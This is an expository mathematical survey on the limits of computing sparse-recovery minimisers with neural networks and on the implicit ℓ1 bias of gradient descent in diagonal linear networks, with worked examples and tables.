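For each sample k and each n = 1, 2, 3, …, the training data include a matrix Aₙ and a measurement y_{k,n}, each within 2⁻ⁿ of the true one. They also include a label x_{k,n} within 2⁻ⁿ of a minimiser of the *approximate* problem given by Aₙ and y_{k,n}.

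The impossibility depends on this detail, because if each label were within 2⁻ⁿ of one true minimiser, a program could reach any accuracy on S by memorising the labels. Now suppose that y = 1 and d is either 2⁻ᵏ or −2⁻ᵏ. In both cases, the data up to n = k may contain the matrix (1, 1) and the label (0.9, 0), which is a correct minimiser for that matrix. The algorithm then cannot determine the sign of d from these data. The true minimisers for the two signs are about 1.27 apart, so any network it returns from these data must be wrong by at least about 0.64 for one of them.

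Colbrook's slides omit the labels from the training data. This loses no information, because Aₙ and y_{k,n} are rational and a program can compute suitable labels. The theorem does not directly apply to networks that learn from true images instead, as those for medical imaging often do.

### Three levels of accuracy

The impossibility theorem holds for basis pursuit with a noise level of at most 1/2 and for both forms of Lasso with λ at most 1. For any whole numbers K > 2 and L ≥ 1, there is a class of pairs (A, S), with the relevant condition numbers at most 1, for which all of the following are true:

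- **K digits:** No algorithm can produce a network with K correct digits for every pair in the class. A randomised algorithm cannot guarantee this with any probability above ½.
- **K − 1 digits:** Some algorithm succeeds on the whole class, but no fixed number of training data is enough.
- **K − 2 digits:** Some algorithm succeeds on the whole class with only L training data, and L can be 1.

According to Colbrook's slides, for every algorithm there is a pair (A, S) for which the network it computes fails to reach K digits of accuracy on *every* measurement in S, not just one.

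"Arbitrarily many training data" also has an unusual meaning here. Each set S has finitely many samples, but the data are infinite because they include every sample at every precision. An algorithm that needs more data therefore needs more digits of the same measurements and the same matrix, which scanning more patients would not provide.

At K − 1 digits, random choices help less as the number of missing measurements grows. For any limit M and any probability p below

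(N − m)/(N + 1 − m),

some training set makes a randomised algorithm fail, or read more than M data, with probability greater than p. With 20 unknowns and 19 measurements, the bound is ½. With 1,000 unknowns and 100 measurements, it is 900/901, or about 99.9 per cent. A blind guess among N + 1 − m equally likely answers would be wrong just as often.

### What counts as a training algorithm

Any procedure that reads finitely many training data and returns a network counts as a training algorithm. It may use any architecture, loss function and optimiser, including randomised ones such as stochastic gradient descent. The proof does not rely on training getting stuck in a local minimum. The result also covers hypothetical machines that can solve the halting problem, that is, decide whether any given program will ever stop.

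The theorem is too general to reflect a weakness specific to neural networks. In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) point out that a computer can evaluate a network to any accuracy if its weights and activation function are computable. A program that could compute the right network could therefore also compute the minimisers, which is already impossible. They stress that their own version of the result holds for any kind of model.

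Thesing and Hansen (2023), in *Which neural networks can be computed by an algorithm?*, proved something close to the converse. They consider a family of functions on a unit cube and algorithms that can read a function's values at grid points to any finite accuracy. If some algorithm can use those values to compute every function in the family to within ε, then an algorithm can also compute ReLU networks accurate to within 12ε. Using networks instead of another method therefore makes the best achievable error at most 12 times larger, a loss of just over one decimal digit of accuracy.

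The number of samples can be very large, however. For functions that have ten inputs and never change faster than their inputs do, Thesing and Hansen prove that about 10²⁵ grid points are sufficient when ε = 0.01.

### An experiment with two kinds of network

Colbrook and colleagues illustrated the theorem on square-root Lasso with λ = 1. They built a 19 × 20 matrix from the discrete cosine transform and used 8,000 training samples, whose minimisers each had six non-zero entries. They compared two kinds of network:

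- LISTA networks (short for learned iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) have layers that imitate the steps of a standard solver, with weights learned from data.
- FIRENETs (fast iterative restarted networks) also imitate a solver, but an algorithm constructs them from the matrix, and their accuracy is guaranteed under certain conditions on it.

The errors below are distances from the network's output to the nearest true minimiser. The data were accurate to within 2⁻ⁿ.

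| K | n | LISTA error | FIRENET error | Largest error allowed for K digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.2999690 | 0.2597827 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.3000000 | 0.2598050 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.3000000 | 0.2598052 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 10, 20 and 30 | 0.0030000 | 0.0025980 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 10, 20 and 30 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 | 0.000001 |

Both networks reached K − 1 digits of accuracy in every case, but never K. Increasing n from 10 to 30 makes the data about a million times more accurate, but the errors did not fall, and for K = 1 they rose slightly.

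The LISTA errors equal 0.3 × 10⁻⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾ to almost every printed digit. This suggests that the three classes differ mainly in scale, as in the two-weight example, where a smaller right-hand side r moved the threshold.

An experiment like this cannot prove the theorem, because the theorem covers every possible algorithm and Colbrook and colleagues tested only two. Either could in principle have failed for an ordinary reason such as poor training. The inputs also came from classes designed to be hard, so the table does not show how often such failures happen on other inputs.

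### Optimal networks and unstable ones

Gazdag and Hansen (2022), in *Generalised hardness of approximation and the SCI hierarchy*, moved from these named minimisation problems to optimal networks for underdetermined linear problems in general. They proved that a threshold may occur for any such problem that is not identically zero, but the result does not imply a threshold in every application. Where one occurs, an optimal network provably exists, but algorithms can compute it only to a certain accuracy ε₀. For errors below ε₀, no amount of computing power is enough, and no randomised algorithm succeeds with probability better than ½.

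They also found cases with a different form of barrier, where a stable optimal network exists but any attempt to compute it more accurately than ε₀ yields an unstable one. A network is stable if a small change in the measurements causes only a small change in its output.

Some instability is unavoidable for a simpler reason. Suppose a network Ψ recovers two images x and x′ to within ε. By the triangle inequality, as Colbrook and colleagues show,

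‖Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − 2ε.

If the measurement matrix is A = (1, 0.999), the two-pixel images (1, 0) and (0, 1) have measurements 1 and 0.999. A network that recovers both images to within 0.01 must change its output by at least 1.39 when the measurement changes by 0.001, so no network can be both accurate and stable on this pair.

In Gazdag and Hansen's case, a network that is both accurate and stable exists, and the instability arises only when one tries to compute it. A user can accept an error above the threshold and keep a stable network, or aim for more accuracy and lose the stability. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) describes a similar paradox for classification, in which accurate and stable networks exist but modern algorithms do not compute them.

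### Is digital hardware to blame?

Holger Boche, Gitta Kutyniok and their co-authors studied the same problems using the theory of Turing machines. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok proved that for basis pursuit with a noise level below 1/4, no program can compute a point within 1/4 of a minimiser for all matrices up to a certain size and all measurements of length at most 1. For square-root Lasso with a rational λ below 5/4, the corresponding error is 1/8.

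The theorem uses Banach–Mazur computability, a very weak notion of computability named after Stefan Banach and Stanisław Mazur. A function is computable in this sense if it turns every computable sequence of inputs into a computable sequence of outputs. A function that is not Banach–Mazur computable is not computable in any of the usual stronger senses either.

The two groups adapted the same basic argument to different assumptions.

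| | Colbrook and colleagues | Boche and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True data | Any complex numbers | Only numbers that a program can approximate to any accuracy |
| Algorithms | Any machine that reads approximations, with or without random choices | Turing machines without random choices |
| Correct answer | Close to any minimiser | Close to one minimiser, fixed in advance for each input |
| Hard inputs | A well-conditioned class built for each K | All matrices up to a certain size |
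| Result | Three levels, with the barrier at any chosen digit | One lower bound on the error |

An algorithm has an easier task when there are fewer possible inputs, so an impossibility proof for all complex numbers might not hold when the inputs are restricted to computable ones. Boche and colleagues checked the earlier proofs and found that they still hold under this restriction.

The definition of a correct answer matters only when a problem has several minimisers. Suppose a program returns a point near one minimiser when asked for two digits of accuracy and a point near a different one when asked for three. Colbrook and colleagues would count both answers as correct, so a problem can be solvable by their standard but unsolvable by one that requires the program to approximate a single minimiser. The choice of standard makes little difference for basis pursuit and square-root Lasso, because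 Boche and colleagues also prove slightly weaker bounds for the distance to the nearest minimiser.

Boche and colleagues suggest that other hardware, such as neuromorphic chips that combine digital and analogue computation, may not have the same limits, because the barrier disappears on a BSS machine with exact input. As with linear programming, however, the barrier remains if the machine receives only approximate input, so an analogue device that measures its inputs to limited precision would face the same jump between minimisers.

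### When the answer is the weights

*Computability of Optimizers* (Lee, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) gives a general test based on the jump. The test applies to problems with two groups of inputs that come arbitrarily close to each other, but whose minimisers stay at least κ apart. If a computable path leads from one group to the other, and a program can tell which group a given minimiser belongs to, then no program can guarantee an error below κ/2 on all inputs. In the original two-weight problem, κ is about 1.41 for d near zero, which gives the familiar bound of 0.707.

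The test applies to linear programs, choosing an investment portfolio, and finding the distribution of signals that carries the most information through a noisy channel. Well-known iterative methods for the last two converge to an optimum, and the objective value converges at a known rate. But no computable stopping rule can guarantee that the current point is close to an optimal one, even though the best objective value may be computable.

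Lee and colleagues also apply the test to training a small ReLU network on at least 14 examples. The network has three inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. It has no bias terms and its output weights are all fixed at 1, so training adjusts only the nine weights between the inputs and the hidden neurons. No program that reads the training data can be guaranteed to find, with an error below 4, weights that minimise the squared training loss.

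The theorem concerns a network's weights, not its predictions, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Very different weights can give nearly the same function, so the theorem does not rule out a program that always finds good predictions. It matters more for methods that read or alter the weights directly, such as techniques that explain a prediction by tracing it back through the network.

Lee and colleagues expect the same to hold for larger networks because minimising the loss should become harder with more parameters, but that reasoning is doubtful. If the inputs are known to be distinct and the network is wide enough, with adjustable constants and output weights, joining the examples with straight segments gives a perfect fit. The weights for this fit depend continuously on the data, so a program can compute them to any accuracy.

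### Learning a network from its own outputs

The clearest case of a network that exists but cannot be learned is one where the network itself produces the training data. In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) distinguish this case from problems that no program can solve. In the first case, the network that produced the data is a correct program, and the question is whether a learning algorithm can recover it.

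When an architecture has at least three neurons in its first hidden layer and a standard activation function such as ReLU, every learning algorithm fails to recover some network with computable weights. For any number of examples n and any distance ε, there is such a network for which the algorithm returns weights more than ε away from all weights that give the same function. This holds whichever n inputs are in the training set. No learning algorithm can therefore reproduce every such network's function exactly.

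The barrier disappears if small errors in the predictions are acceptable. For any ε > 0, an algorithm can find a network of the same architecture whose predictions on the training examples are within ε of the labels. It can test networks with rational weights one at a time, and one will eventually fit because a network of that architecture produced the labels. This search is far too slow to be useful, and fitting the training examples does not by itself guarantee accuracy on other inputs. If the size of the weights is limited, however, the guarantee extends to new inputs near the training examples, and in some cases to the whole input region, provided the examples are close enough together. Exact learning also becomes possible in quantised versions of the problem, where data and weights can take only discrete values.

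This positive result is compatible with the impossibility of achieving K digits of accuracy because the two results use different labels. In the positive result, the labels are a network's own outputs, so they are the correct answers, and the algorithm can read them to any accuracy. In the theorem of Colbrook and colleagues, the labels solve an approximate problem, and the algorithm cannot determine how far they are from solving the true one.

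## Which solution does gradient descent choose when many fit the data?

Gradient descent is one of the algorithms that the impossibility theorems cover, and for some simple models mathematicians can work out exactly which solution it reaches. Its bias towards some exact fits over others, called implicit regularisation, depends on the starting point and on how the parameters enter the model. If a diagonal linear network starts from tiny parameters, gradient descent ends close to a solution of basis pursuit, one of the problems whose minimisers no algorithm can compute to arbitrary accuracy.

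### Linear regression from zero

In plain linear regression, gradient descent that starts at x = 0 ends at the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, give a short argument for this. The gradient of ½‖Ax − y‖₂² is Aᵀ(Ax − y), a weighted sum of the training inputs. Every step adds another such sum, so x always remains a combination of training inputs. Any other exact fit has the form x + n with An = 0, which means that n is perpendicular to every training input. By Pythagoras,

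‖x + n‖₂² = ‖x‖₂² + ‖n‖₂²,

so every other exact fit is longer.

For the two-weight example x₁ + 0.999x₂ = 1, gradient descent ends at about (0.5005, 0.5000), far from the ℓ1 minimiser (1, 0). The loss has no term that favours short vectors. Gradient descent favours them because of its starting point and the form of its steps, and another method can favour a different solution. Coordinate descent, which minimises the loss over one weight at a time, would set x₁ to 1 in its first step and stop at (1, 0). Gunasekar (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, points out that even changing an algorithm's settings can lead to a different solution.

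### The same model with different parameters

A diagonal linear network makes the same predictions as a linear model, but writes each weight as

xᵢ = uᵢᵖ − vᵢᵖ,

and trains u and v instead of x. The number p acts as the depth. One can picture each input passing through its own chain of p multiplications without mixing with the others, so that the weight matrix of every layer is diagonal. If the weights in a chain start out equal, they stay equal, and a single number uᵢ can stand for all of them.

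All the parameters start at the same small value α, the initialisation scale, so x starts at 0. The second chain makes negative weights possible and lets x start at 0 while u and v are nonzero. If u and v also started at 0, the gradient would vanish and the parameters would never change.

The exact fits are the same as before, but gradient descent takes a different path to them. In plain regression, how fast a weight changes does not depend on its current size. Here, uᵢ changes at a rate proportional to uᵢᵖ⁻¹, so larger parameters grow faster and early differences in size tend to widen.

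### Deriving the hidden objective

The derivation uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Take p = 2, and let r(t) = Aᵀ(y − Ax(t)), the direction in which plain regression would move x at time t. By the chain rule,

duᵢ/dt = 2uᵢrᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = −2vᵢrᵢ.

Let Rᵢ be the integral of rᵢ from the start of training to time t. The solutions are uᵢ = α·exp(2Rᵢ) and vᵢ = α·exp(−2Rᵢ), which gives

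xᵢ = α²(exp(4Rᵢ) − exp(−4Rᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(4Rᵢ).

Inverting the hyperbolic sine gives

arcsinh(xᵢ/2α²) = 4Rᵢ.

R is a sum of vectors of the form Aᵀ(…), so it is a linear combination of the training inputs. Here that combination equals x with an inverse hyperbolic sine applied to each entry, rather than x itself as in plain regression.

A standard fact about convex functions completes the argument. A point x minimises a smooth convex function Q among all exact fits if and only if Ax = y and the gradient of Q at x is a combination of training inputs. (Otherwise one could lower Q by moving in some direction that leaves the predictions unchanged.) We therefore need a function whose slope in xᵢ is arcsinh(xᵢ/2α²), and integration gives it:

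Q₂(x) = Σᵢ [xᵢ arcsinh(xᵢ/2α²) − √(xᵢ² + 4α⁴) + 2α²].

This function is strictly convex, so it has only one minimiser among the exact fits, and gradient flow ends there. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found Q₂ in this way, by solving for the function that the optimality condition requires. The argument doesn't need the values of R, which would be very hard to calculate. It also applies before training ends. Wind and colleagues show that at every moment x(t) minimises Q₂ among all weight vectors that match its predictions on the training data.

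For p > 2 the steps are the same, but the parameters grow as powers instead of exponentials. The exponentials give way to

hₚ(s) = (1 − s)^(−p/(p−2)) − (1 + s)^(−p/(p−2)), for s between −1 and 1,

and gradient flow minimises

Qₚ(x) = αᵖ Σᵢ qₚ(xᵢ/αᵖ),

where the derivative of qₚ is the inverse function of hₚ and qₚ(0) = 0.

All this depends on the training loss reaching zero, which Woodworth and colleagues assumed. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2021), in *More is Less*, proved that gradient flow converges to an exact fit whenever one exists, and Wind and colleagues added that the remaining distance shrinks exponentially with training time.

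### Why a small start favours the ℓ1 norm

The formula for Q₂ simplifies at both extremes. If α is very large, xᵢ/2α² is close to zero, where arcsinh(z) ≈ z, and Q₂(x) is approximately Σxᵢ²/4α². Gradient flow then ends near the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, as in plain regression. If α is very small, arcsinh(xᵢ/2α²) is close to ln(xᵢ/α²) for positive xᵢ, and

Q₂(x) ≈ (ln(1/α²) − 1)·‖x‖₁ + Σᵢ |xᵢ| ln|xᵢ|.

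As α shrinks, the factor in front of the ℓ1 norm grows without limit while the second term stays the same. The solution gradient descent chooses therefore approaches the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. If several exact fits tie for the smallest, the second term determines which one it approaches.

The constraint x₁ + ½x₂ = 1 shows the transition for p = 2:

| Initialisation scale α | Solution reached | ℓ1 norm |
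|---|---|---|
| Limit of large α | (0.800, 0.400) | 1.200 |
| 1 | (0.803, 0.394) | 1.197 |
| 0.1 | (0.952, 0.097) | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.010) | 1.005 |
| Limit of small α | (1, 0) | 1 |

With p = 3 and α = 0.1, the solution is already about (0.997, 0.006). Woodworth and colleagues found that greater depth makes the ℓ1 behaviour appear sooner but does not change the limit, which is the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm for every integer depth of 2 or more.

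They found this surprising, because an explicit penalty behaves differently. Adding the sum of the squared parameters to the loss amounts to penalising Σ|xᵢ|^(2/p), which for p > 2 favours sparse solutions even more strongly than the ℓ1 norm does. They also tested whether gradient flow ends at the exact fit whose parameters are closest to the starting point. For p = 2, that fit matches the gradient flow solution in both limits but differs from it in between.

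Solutions that fit the training data perfectly can differ in how well they predict new data. Woodworth and colleagues considered random inputs with d features, of which only k influence the output. The ℓ1 solution predicts well with a number of examples proportional to k·log d, while the Euclidean solution needs a number proportional to d. A tiny α is therefore attractive when few features influence the output, but training then starts very close to the point where the gradient vanishes and takes longer to leave it.

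### From a small norm to a particular minimiser

The ℓ1 result first appeared as a corollary in work by Gunasekar and colleagues on matrices. When the matrices are diagonal, the problem reduces to one about a vector with xᵢ = uᵢ². They showed that if the solutions reached from smaller and smaller starting values converge to an exact fit, the limit has the smallest ℓ1 norm among the non-negative exact fits. Woodworth and colleagues extended this to weights of either sign and described the solution for every α as well as in the limit.

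For every depth, Chou and colleagues explicitly bounded how far the ℓ1 norm of the solution can exceed the minimum. They applied this bound to compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse vector from few measurements. With random Gaussian measurements, gradient flow can recover a vector with s non-zero entries out of N from about s·log(N/s) measurements, as basis pursuit can. Earlier proofs for gradient descent on these networks needed on the order of s² measurements. In their experiments, the network recovered sparse vectors about as often as basis pursuit, and arguably slightly more often.

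They also allowed the parameters to start at different values. For p = 2 this makes no difference in the limit of small starts, but for p > 2 the limit minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm, in which a weight has a smaller coefficient if its parameters start larger. Suppose that p = 3, the constraint is x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 1, and u₂ and v₂ start at twice the value of u₁ and v₁. The coefficient of x₂ is then half that of x₁. If these coefficients are 0.5 and 1, the plain ℓ1 minimiser (1, 0) has a weighted norm of 1, but (0, 1.25) has a weighted norm of only 0.625, so gradient flow ends near the second point. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the weighted rule to deep networks whose layers start at different values.

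The bounds so far concern the solution's ℓ1 norm, but a solution with a nearly minimal norm need not be close to a minimiser. Wind and colleagues therefore bounded the distance from gradient flow's solution to the ℓ1 minimiser that a simpler function selects as α tends to zero. Their proof bounds the distance from each of these two points to a third, the ℓ1 minimiser with the lowest Qₚ. For any fixed data, both distances shrink to zero with α, at a rate that depends on the data.

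### Which minimiser wins a tie

For p = 2, the simplified formula already contains the answer. All ℓ1 minimisers have the same norm, so the first term cannot separate them. The second term is −H(x), where

H(x) = −Σᵢ |xᵢ| ln|xᵢ|

is the entropy, with 0·ln 0 counted as 0. The lowest Q₂ therefore belongs to the ℓ1 minimiser with the greatest entropy. For p > 2 the corresponding approximation is

Qₚ(x) ≈ ‖x‖₁ − (p/2)·αᵖ⁻² Σᵢ |xᵢ|^(2/p),

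so the winner is the ℓ1 minimiser with the largest sum Σ|xᵢ|^(2/p), or equivalently the largest 2/p quasi-norm, (Σ|xᵢ|^(2/p))^(p/2). It is a quasi-norm because it violates the triangle inequality when 2/p is below 1. This is the same sum that an explicit penalty on the squared parameters would make as small as possible.

Both rules select the most spread-out of the ℓ1 minimisers. For the constraint x₁ + x₂ = 1, every point on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) minimises the ℓ1 norm. The entropy is 0 at the ends of the segment and reaches its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, at (½, ½). For p = 3, the quasi-norm is 1 at the ends and √2 in the middle. Symmetry confirms the result, because the two weights start equal and receive the same gradient, so they stay equal.

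Wind and colleagues also give examples in which the winner depends on the depth. One has the constraints

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 3 and 3x₁ + x₃ = 3.

The ℓ1 minimisers form a segment from (1, 2, 0) to (0, 0, 3), and all have norm 3. In the limit of small starts, gradient flow selects:

- (0.654, 1.308, 1.038) for p = 2
- (0.658, 1.316, 1.026) for p = 3
- a point that approaches (0.667, 1.333, 1.000) as p grows.

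The numerical solution of the flow came within about 10⁻⁸ of the predicted point, which rules out the other minimisers on the segment as its limit.

Depth makes little difference here, but the example qualifies the common description of these networks as favouring sparse solutions. The point (0, 0, 3) fits the data with one non-zero weight and has the smallest possible ℓ1 norm, yet gradient flow ends at a point with three non-zero weights. This is typical when several solutions tie for the smallest ℓ1 norm. Wind and colleagues prove that if a weight is non-zero in any of the tied solutions, it is also non-zero in the one selected. The slope of |x| ln|x| is infinite at zero, so moving a weight slightly away from zero while keeping the ℓ1 norm the same always lowers the sum of |x| ln|x| over the weights.

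The rule also reproduces the jump that makes basis pursuit non-computable. Take the constraint x₁ + (1 − d)x₂ = 1. As the starting size α shrinks to zero, the solution approaches (½, ½) if d = 0, but a point on the x₁ axis if d is slightly positive and on the x₂ axis if d is slightly negative. At any fixed α the solution changes gradually with d, so the jump appears only in the limit.

### One weight at a time

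When the starting value α is tiny, the weights become active one after another. For p = 2, x stays close to 0 at first, so r is nearly constant and uᵢ or vᵢ grows like α·exp(2|rᵢ|t), becoming noticeable after a time of about ln(1/α)/(2|rᵢ|). The first weight to appear is therefore the one with the largest |rᵢ|, whose input feature correlates most strongly with the outputs. It settles at its best value in a time that does not depend on α, while the others are still negligible. This changes r, which then determines which weight appears next.

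Pesme and Flammarion proved this description in 2023 for networks of depth 2, and Zhao and colleagues extended it to deeper ones. Both proofs assume that there is always a single next weight, which is false in the three-weight example. The initial correlations there are 12, 3 and 6, so x₁ appears first and settles at 1.2. By then x₂ has completed a quarter of its wait and x₃ half. Their correlations with the remaining error are now 1.8 and 1.2. Their remaining waits, 0.75/1.8 and 0.5/1.2, are equal, so the tie between minimisers shows up as x₂ and x₃ appearing at the same moment.

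*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) relates the whole course of training to Lasso. At depth 2 and in the limit of small initialisation, the average of x from the beginning of training to time t has nearly the lowest Lasso objective for a penalty inversely proportional to t. Stopping early and taking this average therefore has roughly the effect of a heavier ℓ1 penalty. The match is exact if, as the penalty weakens, each weight in the Lasso solution divided by the penalty changes in only one direction. This condition held in 76 per cent of 1,000 random problems with four weights and three examples. Where it failed, the excess in the objective was about ten times larger than where it held, but still below 4 per cent in the cases that Berthier shows. The exact result concerns only the objective value, and Berthier explicitly does not claim that the average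 approaches any particular Lasso minimiser.

Real training takes finite steps and usually estimates the gradient from a random part of the data. Wind and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent stays arbitrarily close to the flow over any fixed period if the steps are small enough. Larger steps can change the solution. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) cites theory in which large steps improve stochastic gradient descent on sparse problems but make plain gradient descent worse. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 result that random noise alone pushes diagonal networks towards sparser solutions than gradient flow reaches. In *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, Matt and Stöger (2025) explain that random errors in the labels, large steps combined with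 stochastic gradients, and weight normalisation all act like a smaller α, so they strengthen the pull towards the ℓ1 minimiser.

### Is there such a rule for other networks?

Gunasekar and colleagues made the first attempt to extend the analysis to ordinary linear networks, whose weight matrices are not diagonal. They conjectured that gradient flow from a tiny start finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and the matrix counterpart of the ℓ1 norm. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning the order of multiplication does not matter, and their experiments on 50 × 50 matrices agreed with the conjecture. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) then gave theoretical and experimental reasons to doubt that any simple norm describes the outcome. Li and colleagues refuted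 the nuclear-norm conjecture a year later.

For nonlinear networks, the difficulty starts with a single neuron. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, trained one ReLU with weights w on three examples:

- input (3, −1, 0), output 16
- input (4, 2, 0), output 18
- input (0, γ, γ), output 0.

The first two examples force w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. The third only requires w₂ + w₃ ≤ 0 for any positive γ, so the set of perfect fits is the same for every such γ, but which of them gradient flow reaches from zero depends on γ. It ends with w₃ at about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

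Suppose gradient flow always minimised some function of the weights among the perfect fits, as it minimises Qₚ in a diagonal network. That function would have the same value at all three solutions, since each would minimise it over the same set. Vardi and Shamir extend this argument to show that the function must be constant for all non-zero weights, so it cannot explain which solution gradient flow reaches. The kink in the ReLU causes this problem. If the activation function is strictly increasing, gradient flow that reaches a perfect fit ends at the one closest to its starting point, as in linear regression.

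An approximate rule still holds for the single ReLU. If gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, the Euclidean norm of the solution is at most twice the smallest possible, which can be enough to guarantee good predictions on new inputs. Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for more approximate rules like this, or for functions that depend on the training data as well as the weights. For a ReLU followed by one trainable output weight, the only exact preference that can be written as a function of the parameters is for a balance between the sizes of the two layers, which does not imply a preference for sparsity or small norms.

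Exact rules exist in some special settings. If the parameters start large enough, a nonlinear network behaves throughout training almost like its linear approximation at the start. Gradient descent then finds the smallest change that fits the data, measured in a norm that depends on the architecture and the starting point. Woodworth and colleagues call this the kernel regime, and argue that it misses much of what makes deep networks useful, because the features do not adapt to the data. In their experiments, standard starting values put nonlinear networks at the edge of this regime. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression* (2024) studies infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and a single input. It proves that mirror flow, a variant of gradient flow that measures distance between parameters differently, selects the same solution as gradient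 flow.

In the March 2026 revision of his paper, Berthier still described the lack of such an account for networks more complex than diagonal ones as a major difficulty for the field. Linking training to the basis pursuit barrier requires knowing which problem gradient descent approximately solves. Nobody has identified that problem for the networks in everyday use, so the barrier does not automatically carry over to them.

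## Why can no single convergence rate hold for all training data?

If a diagonal linear network starts from small enough parameters, gradient flow ends arbitrarily close to a minimiser of basis pursuit. No program can compute how small the parameters must be for every data set. If one could, gradient descent would solve basis pursuit to any accuracy, which the impossibility theorem for inexact input rules out. Wind and colleagues used this contradiction to show that any bound on the distance to the minimiser must depend on the data.

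### The error bound and its constants

Let x_α be the weights that gradient flow reaches from the initialisation scale α, and let x* be the ℓ1 minimiser that it selects as α shrinks. Wind and colleagues prove that for every matrix A with linearly independent rows and every depth p ≥ 2, there are positive constants C₁ and C₂ such that

‖x_α − x*‖₂ ≤ C₁‖y‖₂·(αᵖ/‖y‖₂)^C₂

for every α > 0 and every non-zero y. For p > 2 the exponent C₂ is 1, so the bound shrinks like αᵖ. At p = 3, a start ten times smaller makes it 1,000 times smaller. For p = 2 the exponent depends on A.

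The constants depend on the matrix A but not on the output y. The second part of the theorem shows that the dependence on A is unavoidable, because for every p ≥ 2, no constants work for all matrices. The word "sharp" in the paper's title means only that this dependence cannot be removed. The theorem doesn't show that the paper's values of C₁ and C₂ are the best possible.

### From a convergence rate to an impossible algorithm

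Suppose such universal constants did exist. A program that reads A and y as inexact input could then find a minimiser to within any ε:

1. It chooses α small enough for the bound above to be at most ε/4.
2. It chooses a training time t. At time t, gradient flow is within K₁·exp(−K₂t) of its endpoint, and the program can compute K₁ and K₂ from the data, so it can make this distance at most ε/4 too.
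3. It chooses a step size. Ordinary gradient descent stays within ε/4 of the flow up to time t if its steps are below an explicit limit.
4. It runs gradient descent, reading enough digits of A and y to keep the effect of inexact data and rounding below ε/4.

The four errors add up to at most ε.

The program must also avoid any decision that it cannot make from inexact input. For example, the number of steps is t divided by the step size, rounded down, and the rounded value jumps at whole numbers. Wind and colleagues therefore let the program choose a whole number of steps first and then adjust the step size to fit. Each gradient step uses only additions, multiplications and powers, which a program can compute from approximate numbers. The formulas for t and the step size involve the smallest singular value of A. This value is positive because the rows are independent, so a program that keeps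 reading digits eventually finds a positive lower bound.

The result would be an algorithm for basis pursuit that reaches any accuracy on all data with independent rows and y ≠ 0. Those data include the well-conditioned classes on which no algorithm can guarantee K digits, so the universal constants cannot exist.

*Optimization Insights into Deep Diagonal Linear Networks* (Labarrière, Molinari and colleagues, 2024) later gave convergence guarantees like the one in step 2, some of them exponential, for networks whose layers have separate parameters.

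The argument does not require C₁ and C₂ to be the same for all matrices. The program only needs to compute an upper bound on C₁ and a positive lower bound on C₂ from the data it reads. So the contradiction also rules out constants that vary with A in a computable way.

### Two weights at depth 2 and depth 3

The two-weight example shows how the constants get out of hand. The constraint is

x₁ + (1 − d)x₂ = 1

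for a small d > 0. The ℓ1 minimiser is (1, 0), so x₂ is the unwanted weight, and the distance to the minimiser is about 1.41x₂.

Gradient flow ends at the exact fit with the lowest Qₚ, and at that point the slopes of Qₚ in x₁ and x₂ are in the ratio 1 to 1 − d. Call the first slope s. For p = 2, this gives

x₁ = 2α² sinh(s) and x₂ = 2α² sinh((1 − d)s).

When α is small, s is large and 2 sinh(s) is nearly exp(s). If x₁ is close to 1, then exp(s) ≈ α⁻², and therefore

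x₂ ≈ α²·α^(−2(1−d)) = α^(2d).

With d = 0.01 the exponent is only 0.02. An unwanted weight of 0.01 requires α = 0.01⁵⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

For p = 3, the hyperbolic sine gives way to h₃(s) = (1 − s)⁻³ − (1 + s)⁻³:

x₁ = α³h₃(s) and x₂ = α³h₃((1 − d)s).

For x₁ to be close to 1, the term (1 − s)⁻³ must be about α⁻³, so 1 − s ≈ α. Then 1 − (1 − d)s ≈ α + d, and

x₂ ≈ (α/(α + d))³.

If α is much smaller than d, this is about α³/d³. With d = 0.01, reducing the unwanted weight to 0.01 requires α/(α + d) ≈ 0.215, so α ≈ 0.0027 is small enough.

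These are the endpoints for d = 0.01:

| Initialisation scale α | Endpoint for p = 2 | Endpoint for p = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.512, 0.493) | (0.555, 0.450) |
| 0.01 | (0.524, 0.481) | (0.882, 0.119) |
| 0.001 | (0.535, 0.469) | (0.999, 0.001) |

At depth 2, a start of 0.001 still leaves almost half the weight on the wrong feature. Greater depth helps a great deal, but no depth removes the dependence on d. The next table gives the approximate α that brings the unwanted weight down to 0.01:

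| d | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.027 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.0027 | 0.033 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.00027 | 0.011 |

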